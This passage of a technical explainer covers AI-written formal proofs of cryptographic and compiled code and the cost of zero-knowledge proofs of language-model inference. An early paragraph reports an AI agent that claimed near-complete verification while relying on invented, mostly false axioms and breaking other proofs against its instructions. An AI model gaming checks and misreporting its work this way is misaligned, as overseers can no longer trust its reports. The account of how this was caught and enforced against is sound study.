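| Curve25519-dalek, without CryptoProver | Claude Fable 5 | 7.4 hours | $1,117 | At least 7 errors left |
| ChaCha20 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 minutes | $4 | Fully verified |

The original Curve25519-dalek proof took three people five months of focused effort, according to its developers. Sun and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the five months are calendar time and the 11.4 hours exclude the work people did beforehand. They also tuned CryptoProver on this library. The ChaCha20 result is smaller but in one respect more convincing, because nobody had verified that code before. People first had to write a formal version of the cipher's published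 standard.

In the run without CryptoProver, the agent claimed to have finished. An early version of the system reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but a manual audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) the agent had invented. Ten of the 11 relied on false axioms. One axiom asserted that any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken proofs in other modules. The agent's instructions forbade both practices, but no program enforced those rules.

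Kleppmann's argument that a proof checker makes a model's proofs safe to accept therefore holds only if the model can't change the claim or add assumptions. CryptoProver now rejects any round of work in which the agent alters a fixed contract, adds an axiom, breaks another module or edits the checking tools. Starting from a fresh session, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements without cheating, for $45.

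The proof assumes that the human-written contracts, 48 axioms, Verus and its solver are correct. It does not cover timing, so an attacker might still learn a secret key by measuring how long the code takes to run. For ChaCha20, it covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster ones that use special processor instructions.

Other projects report similar savings but measure them less precisely. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant of that name, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. The work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days. Falda's agents removed 26 unproved assumptions about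 a trading platform's consensus software in 17 hours. Falda calculates that this was sixty times faster per assumption than the team's own earlier method. In Falda's system, a person has to vouch that theorems proved in different tools match the claims they are meant to support.

### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about source code doesn't cover the other software needed to run it. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attack on a file-compression library that has a correctness proof in Lean. Claude spent a night fuzzing the library, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In nearly 106 million runs, it found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run and that the proof didn't cover.

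To close this gap, one can prove properties of the machine code itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, presents such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Each test feeds data into a library through an entry point and fails if the program crashes. The team turned the expected outcome into a specification that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

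The work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines. It reports a proof of roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines, but 180 million fits better with 239 programs of about 18,000 instructions each. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

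Reusing fuzz tests made the specifications easier to write but limited what they cover. A library that silently returns the wrong answer can satisfy its specification unless the test contains an assertion about the output. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 or ARM processors, and most people link these libraries against a different, more complicated version of the standard C library.

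Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that an ordinary C program on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code as the RISC-V version does. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V, while the optimised x86 version has 316 and 45. Leip's team started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering every run of one x86 program, from launch to exit. But the proof assumes one particular processor model, and it allows the program to crash during start-up.

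*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves much richer properties at this level. It verifies the machine code of Signal's protocol library for ARM processors, proving among other properties that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

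### How long checking takes

A proof of millions of lines is too long for people to read, so a machine must be able to check it in reasonable time. In Lean and Rocq, a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. The kernel doesn't repeat the search for the proof, so its running time depends on the steps and not on how long they took to find. One line of source code may expand into a few steps or many thousands, so line counts are only a rough guide to checking time.

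A recent mathematical proof gives some idea of the scale. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers accepted it. Lean's community certified the proof the day after its release, so the checks behind that decision can't have taken much more than a day.

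A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both versions with separate computer checks. The second is about 230 times shorter, though checking it won't necessarily be 230 times faster. Most of the first proof's length evidently came from the way Claude found it rather than from the theorem. The same may be true of very long proofs about software. If so, shortening them once would save time on every later check.

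Long proofs are also easier to check if they consist of many separate parts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a proof of 13 million lines with 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about 440 lines per theorem. A checker can verify one theorem while taking the statements of the others as given, which lets many processors work at once. If somebody rewrites the proof of one theorem without changing the theorem's statement, the other proofs remain valid.

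Checking time matters more for software than for mathematics. A day is a short wait for a theorem that will never change, but a team that changes its code ten times a day can't wait that long for each check. Whenever the code changes, Falda's system re-checks the theorems it relies on and stops the build if one fails.

Checking is usually the smaller part of the work. Sun and colleagues ran CryptoProver on every unfinished proof in Curve25519-dalek, including those in the trusted collection. The verifier took 19% of the active time, and the agent and the software controlling it took the rest.

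### Time-outs and modular proofs

The solver-based verifiers Verus and Dafny search for a proof again each time they run, rather than storing a detailed proof for a kernel to check. Verification can therefore fail even when the code is correct and the annotations are sensible.

One reason is that branches multiply the number of cases to check, as undecided ReLU units did. A program that runs 100 functions in a row, each with three yes-or-no branches, has up to 2<sup>300</sup> paths. Solvers have ways to avoid examining every path, but these don't always work. Multiplication causes trouble even without branches. No algorithm can decide every statement about multiplying whole numbers, so solvers rely on rules of thumb and stop without an answer when they reach a limit.

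Contracts keep the problem small. When Verus checks a function that calls another, it uses only the other function's contract, not its code. In the example, it can check each function's eight paths separately, for a total of 800. But someone has to write 100 contracts, each strong enough for the functions that depend on it. Until recently this was skilled human work. Dafny's developers note that most programmers have never learned the logic that such annotations require, and propose a tool that uses a language model to add them.

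Splitting also helps within a single proof. Both models in Sun and colleagues' experiment got stuck on the same statement about Curve25519-dalek, and giving the solver more time didn't help. They succeeded after breaking the statement into smaller lemmas (intermediate results). Since the agent can attempt separate lemmas in parallel, four workers took 23 minutes to finish a set of jobs that would have taken 74 minutes in sequence.

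Proofs completed separately can still fail when combined, so the whole library needs a final check. In one test, the agent divided a file of 23 lemmas into four groups and proved 11 of the lemmas. The combined file then failed because some lemmas called one another recursively without a proof that the recursion ended. Some statements are also hard to split. CryptoProver tried to complete every proof in Curve25519-dalek and finished 1,430 of 1,433. The human-written proof had also left the remaining three unfinished.

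### When the code changes

Proofs need maintenance for as long as the code does. According to bliudze.pages.dev's *Formal verification goes mainstream*, a small change to a program can break its proof in ways that take a lot of work to fix, which made verification look impractical for code that changes every day.

Language models seem to be reducing this cost too. In the Move project, Claude repaired the proofs. An early version of CryptoProver broke five proofs in other modules, and a later run fixed them all in about 12 minutes for $4. The run on all 1,433 unfinished proofs cost $748, or 52 cents per completed proof. At these prices, a team could discard a broken proof and generate a new one, provided the contracts were still right.

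It is less clear how easy the generated proofs will be to maintain over years of changes. Sun and colleagues call this a pressing open question, and their comparison with the human-written proof gives some reason for concern. For lemmas that appear in both, the agent's version is typically shorter, at 12 lines against 17. But the agent used the solver to handle multiplication in a single step 409 times, compared with 92 times in the human version. Such calls are more likely to time out after a small change, and the error message may not identify the step that failed. The human-written proof often spells out many small steps instead, which takes more lines but makes a failure easy to locate.

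Proofs about machine code are harder to maintain because a new compiler version can rearrange a program's instructions even when the source code hasn't changed. The team then has to update the proof, but the team no longer has to trust the compiler.

### What people still have to write

The effort needed to find proofs has fallen the most, from person-years to hours or weeks on the projects described here. The effort needed to write specifications has not fallen nearly as much. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this work by using tests other people had written. CryptoProver started from contracts people had already prepared, and its creators describe writing the requirements as the last major human task.

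Succinct builds cryptographic proof systems and, like the makers of FlashProve, wanted machine-checked proofs about its own protocols. Its paper *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude produced the proofs with little human involvement, and that the effort exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. The company found it harder to write the trusted base, which is the set of definitions and statements on which the proofs depend. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, similarly conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and to modelling the system.

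Leip points out that a proof checker and a description of a processor have to be written only once, and later projects can reuse them. This helps because the Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, about three times the length of seL4's C code. But new statements have to be written about each program, and someone who understands the program has to read them.

The bank's provider could therefore aim quite soon to prove that no request can crash its serving software, since not crashing means much the same thing for every program. A proof that the software never sends one customer's answer to another would be more valuable, but before an agent could start on it, someone at the provider would have to define a customer, a session and an answer throughout the serving code, including when forty requests share a batch.

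## How a cryptographic proof of a model's computation is made

Even correct serving software can run the wrong model. To convince the bank that an answer came from the promised weights, the provider has to prove that it carried out a long calculation, most of which is matrix multiplication. Checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the simplest checking method in 1977.

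### Freivalds' check

Suppose the provider claims that AB = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. Br is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Br) is (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). Cr is (19 + 44, 43 + 100), which is also (63, 143). If the provider had written 51 instead of 50 in the bottom-right entry of C, Cr would have been (63, 145) and the check would have failed.

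Some false matrices still pass. If the top row of C were (21, 21), Cr would again be (63, 143), because the two errors cancel for this r. The provider must therefore commit to C before it learns r. If each entry of r is chosen at random from p values, a false C passes with probability at most 1/p.

Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². For n = 5,000, that is 125 billion multiplications versus 75 million. But the verifier needs all three matrices to run the check, and the bank doesn't have the weights. A proof system has to reduce the work by a similar amount for a verifier who can't see the weights or the intermediate results.

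### From floating point to whole numbers

A transformer layer first normalises each token's vector by rescaling it to a standard size. Matrix products then turn the vector into a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values with them. Another matrix product follows, then a second normalisation and a feed-forward block, which has three more products and a non-linear function. The prover in *Sable* handles these steps for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each token's vector.

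AI chips do this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. The result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Serving software changes the order depending on the batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different numbers each time it runs. If the difference changes one token, every later token may change too. A proof shows that certain equations hold exactly, so it needs a calculation with only one correct result.

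For this reason, most provers replace the model with an integer function. A weight of 0.37 might become 47, to be divided by 128 later. In *Sable*, the numbers entering a matrix product are normally integers from −127 to 127. Each row of activations shares one power-of-two scale, as does each column of weights. The sum of products is therefore an exact integer, which the prover rescales and rounds once at the end. Fixed tables supply the exponentials and inverse square roots. To have a proof for every honest answer, the provider has to serve customers the integer function, which is somewhat less accurate than the original model.

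Song keeps the server's own floating-point arithmetic instead, partly because failures to produce a proof can leak information about the model's hidden values. The system records the server's intermediate results. The prover then recomputes a random sample of blocks from their recorded inputs and shows that each recorded output lies within a rounding bound. Errors don't build up from layer to layer, because every block starts from recorded inputs.

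Unlike an exact integer proof, the bounds leave the provider some room to cheat. The provider can skip an attention key with a very small weight, because this changes the output by no more than rounding does. Song found that, on a model with 4 billion parameters and contexts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider who knew exactly which keys to drop could save 34% to 55% of the computation. Recording one more quantity from the softmax reduced the saving to between 19% and 37%.

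### Committing to the weights

The prover works in a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every sum or product is reduced to its remainder after division by p. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19, and −5 is another name for 96. *Sable* uses p = 2,130,706,433, which fits in a 32-bit machine word. Fields are useful for proofs because a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere equals zero at no more than d points. Two different polynomials of low degree therefore disagree at almost every point, so comparing them at a random point will very probably reveal the difference.

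To commit to N weights, the provider treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at 2N points. Changing a single weight would change more than half of these values, because two different polynomials with N coefficients agree at fewer than N points. The provider then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the values in small groups and repeatedly hashing pairs of the results until a single short hash is left, which it publishes. To reveal one value later, the provider also supplies the hashes next to that value's path through the tree, about two dozen for a tree over 16 million values.

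The provider can reuse this commitment, but for each answer it must make new commitments to the intermediate results, including every rounded output and every attention probability. As in Freivalds' check, these commitments must come before the random challenges.

### Proving the matrix products

The sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one number from each matrix. The first step is to find a formula that matches each matrix at its entries and also has values in between. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and let x be the row of C, y its column, and k the index that A and B share. Then

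C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy, A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k, and B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y.

Setting x = 1 and y = 1 in the first formula gives 50, the bottom right entry of C. The rule for matrix multiplication, C(x, y) = A(x, 0)B(0, y) + A(x, 1)B(1, y), holds for all values of x and y, not only 0 and 1. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks random values, say x = 2 and y = 3, and the prover claims that C(2, 3) = 100.
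2. With these values, A(2, k) = 5 + k and B(k, 3) = 8 + 2k. The prover multiplies them and sends the result, g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The prover supplies A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in C. C(2, 3) would then be 106, and the prover would need a different quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so the false one would almost certainly have the wrong value at a random k. The prover would then have to give a false value in place of the 9 or the 16.

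The 16 comes from the weights, and the provider proves it by opening the commitment. The 9 comes from the layer's input, which an earlier step produced, so it becomes a claim about that step's output. The proof therefore works backwards through the model, starting at the answer and ending at the prompt.

When the shared index has n values instead of two, the protocol needs log₂ n rounds. Each round fixes one binary digit of the index and halves the remaining work. Before the first round, the prover uses x to collapse A into a single vector and y to do the same to B. Each collapse takes about n² operations, and the rounds together take only a small multiple of n. The prover still has to compute the product, which takes n³ operations, but proving it adds only on the order of n² more. In one feed-forward product of Qwen2.5-32B with 4,096 tokens, the multiplication takes about 580 billion operations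 and the collapsing about 163 million.

In practice, the two parties don't exchange messages. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything it would have sent so far, which is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A dishonest prover can then keep altering its messages until it gets a challenge that lets a false proof pass, so even a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt is too high. *Sable* draws its sumcheck challenges from a larger field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, each made up of four ordinary field elements. One multiplication in the larger field takes sixteen ordinary multiplications.

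### Lookup arguments for the other steps

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but rounding, softmax and normalisation need another method. The older method was to write each number in binary and prove facts about every bit, which multiplied the number of values in the proof. A lookup argument instead shows that every value in a long list appears in a fixed table.

Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the prover has looked up 3, 5 and 3. It commits to the number of times it used each entry, which is 0, 2 and 1. The verifier then checks that

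1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 0/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

at a random Z. If the list had contained a 4, the left side would have had a term 1/(Z − 4), and no choice of counts could match it. To look up a function such as an exponential, the prover combines the input u and the output v into a single number u + βv, with another random number β, and the table contains the correct combinations. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, arranged this check as a sumcheck over whole tensors (arrays of numbers), which graphics processors can handle in parallel. Many earlier lookup arguments had worked sequentially.

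Proving that a number was rounded correctly requires only a table of small whole numbers. To prove that 1,003 divided by 16 rounds to 63, the prover commits to 63 and uses the table to show that 1,003 + 8 − 16 × 63, which is 3, lies between 0 and 15. No other whole number in place of 63 would give a result in that range. A rounding in *Sable* typically takes one committed value and two lookups, the second of which limits the size of the rounded number.

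Normalisation divides a row by the square root of its mean square. The prover can obtain the sum of squares with a sumcheck, then look up the inverse square root of the sum's leading 16 bits. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) instead checks the root by squaring. For example, to show that the square root of 130 rounds down to 11, the prover only needs to show that 11² ≤ 130 < 12².

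Softmax takes more steps because each output depends on a whole row of scores. For each row, the prover in *Sable* does the following.

1. It names the key with the highest score and subtracts every score from this maximum.
2. It looks up the exponential of each (negated) difference. The table has no entries for differences below zero, so the lookup fails if any score is higher than the claimed maximum.
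3. It adds up the exponentials, uses them to form a weighted sum of the value vectors, and divides by the total with the help of a table of reciprocals.

The exponential table has about 8 million entries. Sun and colleagues' zkLLM avoids such a large table by splitting each score into digits. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so three 8-bit digits need three tables of 256 entries instead of a single table of about 17 million. zkLLM also replaces the division with a check that each row of outputs adds up to 1.

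### Values that wrap around

In a finite field of prime size p, a number and the same number plus p are equal, so a false computation can pass. Suppose p is 101 and the prover has to divide 50 by 8 and round, which gives 6. The remainder is 50 + 4 − 8 × 6 = 6, which passes a lookup showing that it lies between 0 and 7. But if the prover claims that the answer is 19, the remainder is 54 − 8 × 19 = −98, which equals 3 in this field and also passes. A second lookup showing that the answer is at most 12 would prevent this, since no false answer from 0 to 12 gives a remainder that wraps into the allowed range.

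Real provers need such bounds throughout. When normalising a row, *Sable* writes the sum of squares as a 16-bit number times a power of two. A sum of 130,050 should be written as 32,512 × 4, with a remainder of 2. But 130,050 × 2<sup>14</sup> equals p + 32,767, which is 32,767 modulo p, so without a bound on the input the prover could write the sum as 32,767 / 2<sup>14</sup>, or about 2. The test suite includes another forgery, which targets the requantisation of queries and keys in a newer model and changes every token a small test model generates. The finished verifier rejects it, but would accept it if the requantisation equation were written in its more obvious form.

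Wraparound can also break the lookup argument. If the prover looks up a forbidden value, such as 4, exactly p times, the terms add up to p/(Z − 4), which is zero in the field, and the forbidden lookups go undetected. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so *Sable* splits them into groups of about a billion, fewer than p, and counts each group separately.

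A larger prime makes wrapping easier to avoid. The prime in zkLLM is so large that any intermediate value fits, but each number takes several machine words, which slows the arithmetic. *Sable* uses a small prime, which allows fast arithmetic, but every kind of step needs its own proof that nothing can wrap.

### Opening the commitments

The earlier steps leave only a long list of claims about the values of committed polynomials at random points. The prover combines these claims with random coefficients into one claim about one polynomial. It then folds this polynomial repeatedly until it is short enough to send in full. Each fold uses a new random challenge to merge pairs of values, which halves the polynomial's length.

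The verifier checks the folding at random positions. *Sable* uses 153 positions, and a cheating prover passes each check with a probability of about 0.72, so it passes all 153 with a probability of about 2<sup>−73</sup>. The prover must also solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before it learns the positions. Every attempt to cheat requires this extra work, which brings the security level to about 2<sup>−103</sup>.

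Openings make up more than half of *Sable*'s proof for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Sable* stores its committed values in columns of up to 8 million entries, and each of the 153 checks reads four positions in every column. With 32,600 columns and four bytes per value, the openings total 80 million bytes.

### Why the small steps dominate

Running Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens takes about 130 trillion multiplications, nearly all of them in matrix products. The proof makes 108 billion lookups, or one for every 1,200 multiplications. Rounding and softmax are a minor part of inference but the larger part of the proof, because sumcheck greatly reduces the work of proving the matrix products. Collapsing all the weight matrices takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or 33 billion.

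A lookup also takes far more work than an 8-bit multiplication. To add up the fractions, the prover combines them in pairs, and each addition takes three multiplications in the larger field, as in a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd). The prover then proves each level of this tree of additions with another sumcheck. AI chips have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers in bulk, but not for field arithmetic.

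Committing to a value takes even more time, because the prover has to encode it and hash the result. *Sable* estimates that a commitment takes about one and a half times as much work as a lookup. According to the paper, commitments, lookups and the terms of the equations account for almost all of the prover's work. In a profile of one layer, the feed-forward block's lookups and equations took 133 milliseconds, softmax took 119, part of the openings took 100, and preparing data took 268.

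### How the cost grows

Let W be the number of weights, L the number of layers, d the width of a layer, h the number of attention heads and S the number of tokens. The prover's time is roughly

aW + bLdS + cLhS²/2,

where a, b and c depend on the proof system and the hardware. The first term covers the weights, which the prover has to open once per proof. The second covers rounding, normalisation and the other steps that handle each token separately. The third covers attention, because each of the S tokens has a score for itself and every earlier token, in every head and layer.

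Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples its weights but only doubles the values to round for each token. With long inputs, proving therefore takes less time per weight in a wide model than in a narrow one. Adding layers increases all three terms in proportion.

Measurements from *Sable* on Qwen2.5-32B show how the terms combine. In the table, the number of attention probabilities is calculated from the model's dimensions, and the last four rows are multiples of the figures for one 4,096-token sequence.

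| | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | Four sequences of 4,096 | One sequence of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed values, without weights | 83 billion | 321 billion | 603 billion |
| Of these, attention probabilities | 22 billion | 89 billion | 346 billion |
| Prover time | 1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Graphics memory | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Proof size | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Verifier time | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Proving four short sequences together takes less than four times as long as proving one, partly because they share the work on the weights. The saving is greater for a mixture-of-experts model, because the proof has to open all the model's weights even though each token uses only a few of its many sub-networks. On one such model, proving four sequences took 2.15 times as long as proving one.

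The long sequence has as many tokens as the four short ones together but four times as many attention probabilities. Beyond about 12,000 tokens, attention probabilities outnumber all of this model's other committed values except the weights. At 100,000 tokens, the prover would have to commit to about seven times as many values per token as at 4,096. Inference also has a term that grows quadratically with sequence length, but serving software never stores the full table of scores. The prover has to commit to every probability because each one is the result of a lookup. Models in which most layers attend only to recent tokens would avoid most of this work.

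The committed values for 16,384 tokens would fill several terabytes if the prover kept them all in memory. *Sable* first goes through the model forwards to make the commitments, keeping only the vectors that pass between layers. It then goes backwards to make the proof, recomputing each layer's values when it reaches that layer, and recomputes them once more to answer the verifier's checks. Peak graphics memory therefore depends on the size of the largest layer, not the number of layers. Even so, a sequence of 32,768 tokens didn't fit on a processor with 96 gigabytes of memory.

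The verifier's work grows slowly because doubling the length of a list adds only one round to a sumcheck. From the shortest case in the table to the longest, the number of committed values, including weights, grew more than fivefold, while the verifier's field multiplications grew by half and its hashing somewhat more than doubled.

Proof size depends mostly on the type of commitment. Sun and colleagues keep zkLLM's proofs short with commitments based on elliptic curves, which need the larger and slower field. A prover can also get short proofs through recursion, which means making a second proof that the verifier would accept the first. *Sable* estimates that the first such step would take about 10% of the original proving work, though its developers have built only part of it.

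### General circuits and protocols for tensors

The provers described so far use a separate protocol for each operation in a transformer. The alternative is to compile the model into a general circuit, a long list of simple equations that an existing proof system can handle whatever the program does. A direct translation needs one equation per multiplication, so the feed-forward product above would need 580 billion equations.

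Wang reduces this number in a general-purpose proof system called Kimchi with a relative of Freivalds' check. It uses powers of a random number z to combine all the entries of C into one number. With the matrices from the start of this section and z = 2, the combination is

19 + 2 × 22 + 4 × 43 + 8 × 50 = 635.

Combining the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way gives

(1 + 4 × 3)(5 + 2 × 6) + (2 + 4 × 4)(7 + 2 × 8) = 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 = 635.

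The 17 and 23 are the entries of Br from Freivalds' check. For an a by n matrix times an n by b matrix, the number of equations falls from the order of anb to an + nb, about the same saving as with sumcheck. Wang's system can also reuse its proof about a weight matrix for later requests. The matrices are still too large for one circuit, so the system proves small segments and merges the proofs recursively, which keeps the final proof the same size for any size of model.

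Sun and colleagues argue that general proof systems suit language models poorly because they ignore the structure of the computation and make limited use of parallel hardware. But with specialised protocols, new model designs need new protocols. To support two newer Qwen models, *Sable* had to add steps for normalising queries and keys and for choosing experts, each with its own bounds to prevent wrapping. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is a compromise between the two approaches. It provides a library of efficient proofs for individual operations that developers can combine to suit different models.

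### What zero-knowledge adds

Each proof in *Sable* reveals a few hundred encoded values from every column of weights. Since any half of the encoded values determine the whole column, anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the weights. If the bank received a thousand proofs a day, as in the earlier budget example, it could do this after about 19 days.

To prevent this, the prover adds random coefficients to each polynomial before encoding it. With t random coefficients, any t of the encoded values look random and reveal nothing about the weights. The prover must also disguise its sumcheck messages, for instance by adding a random polynomial to them. Short proofs that hide the prover's data and need no exchange of messages, such as Anthropic's FlashProve, are called zkSNARKs.

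One FlashProve weight commitment serves only about 16 million requests, because each time the provider opens the weights, it uses up some of the random coefficients. Song's commitment has no such limit, because the prover checks the opened weights inside the proof and never shows them to the verifier.

Keeping the weights secret seems to add little computation. Succinct reports that its VEIL compiler adds zero-knowledge to hash-based proofs of this type with about 3% more prover work. Secret weights also need a one-off proof that they lie in the permitted range, because the guarantees against wrapping depend on it and outsiders can't inspect the weights to check. For Qwen2.5-32B, this would take about 33 billion lookups, less than 5% of the number in a single proof for 16,384 tokens.

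Zero-knowledge proofs can even save work by making it safe to prove different customers' requests together. In *Sable*, anyone who checks a batch must see every prompt and answer in it, so a provider can prove four requests together only if they all come from the same customer or the checker is an auditor allowed to read them all.

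## What it costs to prove a language model's answers

Proving a language model's output took about one-fiftieth as much processor time in November 2026 as in 2024, for a model of the same size and a text of the same length. It still took roughly 40 to 95 times as long as computing the output. Most of the evidence comes from two systems published in the same month, Anthropic's FlashProve and *Sable*. They prove different statements about different models, and their developers measured the overhead against different servers.

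### From image classifiers to 400 billion parameters

Early provers handled only small networks, such as the image classifiers for which zkCNN adapted the sumcheck protocol in 2021. In 2024, zkLLM proved inferences by language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. In 2025, zkGPT proved an inference by GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller than the largest of those models, in about 22 seconds without a graphics processor.

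These times are hard to compare because the models and texts differ in size. A fairer measure is proving time in seconds per billion parameters per 1,000 tokens. *Sable* took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 33 billion parameters. That gives 92.5 / (33 × 4.1), or about 0.7. The paper's comparison with zkLLM implies a figure of about 30 for the older system, although newer hardware accounts for part of the difference.

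Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Meta that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about 9 seconds, which is 5,700 times faster. But the earlier prover was unusually slow, taking about 3,200 seconds per billion active parameters, a hundred times slower than zkLLM. FlashProve is about 50 times faster than zkLLM, a speedup similar to that of *Sable*.

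In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described proofs such as zkLLM's as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. This was accurate for the systems it cited, but by November the best provers took less than a hundred times as long as inference. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how several groups had narrowed the gap over two years. The report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

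### Speed and batching

FlashProve averages about 110 proved tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor made by Nvidia, when it handles a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17.41 tokens a second for a single request, 111.23 for a batch of 24 and 123.31 for a batch of 64, though the batch of 64 may not run reliably on an 80-gigabyte card.

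A single request therefore takes 59 seconds, and a batch of 24 takes 221. These times fit a fixed 52 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. This formula gives 503 seconds for a batch of 64, close to the measured 531. Most of the fixed time is probably spent on work on the weights, which the prover has to stream from main memory for every batch. If the formula is right, throughput would not exceed about 145 tokens a second, however large the batch.

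Batching saves processor time but delays the proof. A bank customer who didn't want to wait for a batch could have a proof in about a minute, but it would take more than six times as much processor time as one made in a batch of 24. Proving is also much slower than serving, so proving answers as fast as eight fully loaded H100s produce them would take another 576 to 752 H100s.

The table compares the main results. The figures in the fifth column count only the parameters that each token uses.

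| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Seconds per billion parameters per 1,000 tokens | Overhead and baseline | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Older graphics processor | about 2,000 | 30 | Thousands, against ordinary inference | One inference, weights hidden |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 72–94, against 8-bit serving on eight H100s | By default, one token per request, weights hidden |
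| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 1,024 | 3.6 | About 460, against the same server | The same |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 0.7 | 41–50, against its own integer engine | The whole reply, weights not hidden |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4 × 4,096 | 0.5 | The same | The same |
| *Sable* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 6 | The same | The same |

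Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Proving 4,096 tokens on it took 84.7 seconds, only slightly less than on Qwen2.5-32B, which uses ten times as many parameters per token. FlashProve handles mixture-of-experts models better, partly because it spreads the work on the weights over a larger batch.

### How much of a reply the proof covers

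FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens a second counts tokens the model has processed, and the proof doesn't check that the model chose each one. According to *Sable*, the default check covers one token and shows that it is the model's highest-scoring continuation of the preceding text, which can be up to 1,024 tokens long.

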